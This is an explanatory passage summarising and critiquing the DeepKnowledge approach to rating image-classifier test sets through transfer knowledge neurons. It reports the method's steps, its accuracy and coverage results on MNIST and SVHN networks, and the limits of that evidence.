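Comparing classifiers under new conditions takes images from those conditions. Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024), in *DeepKnowledge*, proposed looking inside the network instead, for neurons that respond to unfamiliar images in much the same way as to familiar ones. They call these transfer knowledge neurons and use them to rate test sets:

1. Run the training images and a set of outside images through the network. For an MNIST network, the outside set can be EMNIST or Fashion-MNIST. For each image, note which neuron responds most strongly and how strongly.
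2. For each neuron, turn these strongest responses into one probability distribution over the training images and one over the outside images. Compute the Hellinger distance between them, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common.
3. Keep the neurons with a small distance (0.01 to 0.05) that respond most strongly to more outside images than training images.
4. For some of these neurons, compute the share of activation-cluster combinations that the test set reaches, as in importance-driven coverage.

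To check that the chosen neurons matter, Missaoui and colleagues retrained each network on the images that activated them most, taken from 40 percent of the official test set, and then scored it on the other 60 percent. LeNet-5's accuracy on MNIST rose from 98.10 to 99.04 percent, compared with 98.89 when they used randomly chosen neurons. ResNet-18's accuracy on SVHN rose from 95.77 to 95.90 percent, a gain of about 20 images. The gains are mostly small and were all measured on images from the original source, so they don't show that the networks got better at classifying images from other sources.

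On a small MNIST network, the coverage figure rose from 37 to about 50 percent when Missaoui and colleagues added adversarial images to the test set. Neuron coverage did not rise, but k-multisection and boundary coverage did. The experiment had no control with harmless noise, so the rise need not reflect faults.

The result also depends heavily on the outside set, even when the network and test set stay the same. With 30 percent of the transfer neurons, the official MNIST test set covered 30 percent of the combinations on LeNet-1 when the outside set was Fashion-MNIST and 71 percent when it was EMNIST. For LeNet-5 on SVHN, coverage was 40 percent with EMNIST and 14 percent with GTSRB. Missaoui and colleagues advise choosing outside images from the same broad category as the training images, but this still leaves the tester a good deal of choice.

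They report coverage for these outside sets but not accuracy. Accuracy would make no sense on Fashion-MNIST, because a picture of a shoe has no correct digit. Their results therefore don't show whether networks with more transfer neurons keep more of their accuracy on new images. Checking that would take a group of networks like Preethi and colleagues' nine, with a count of transfer neurons for each network and its accuracy on both the original and the changed images.
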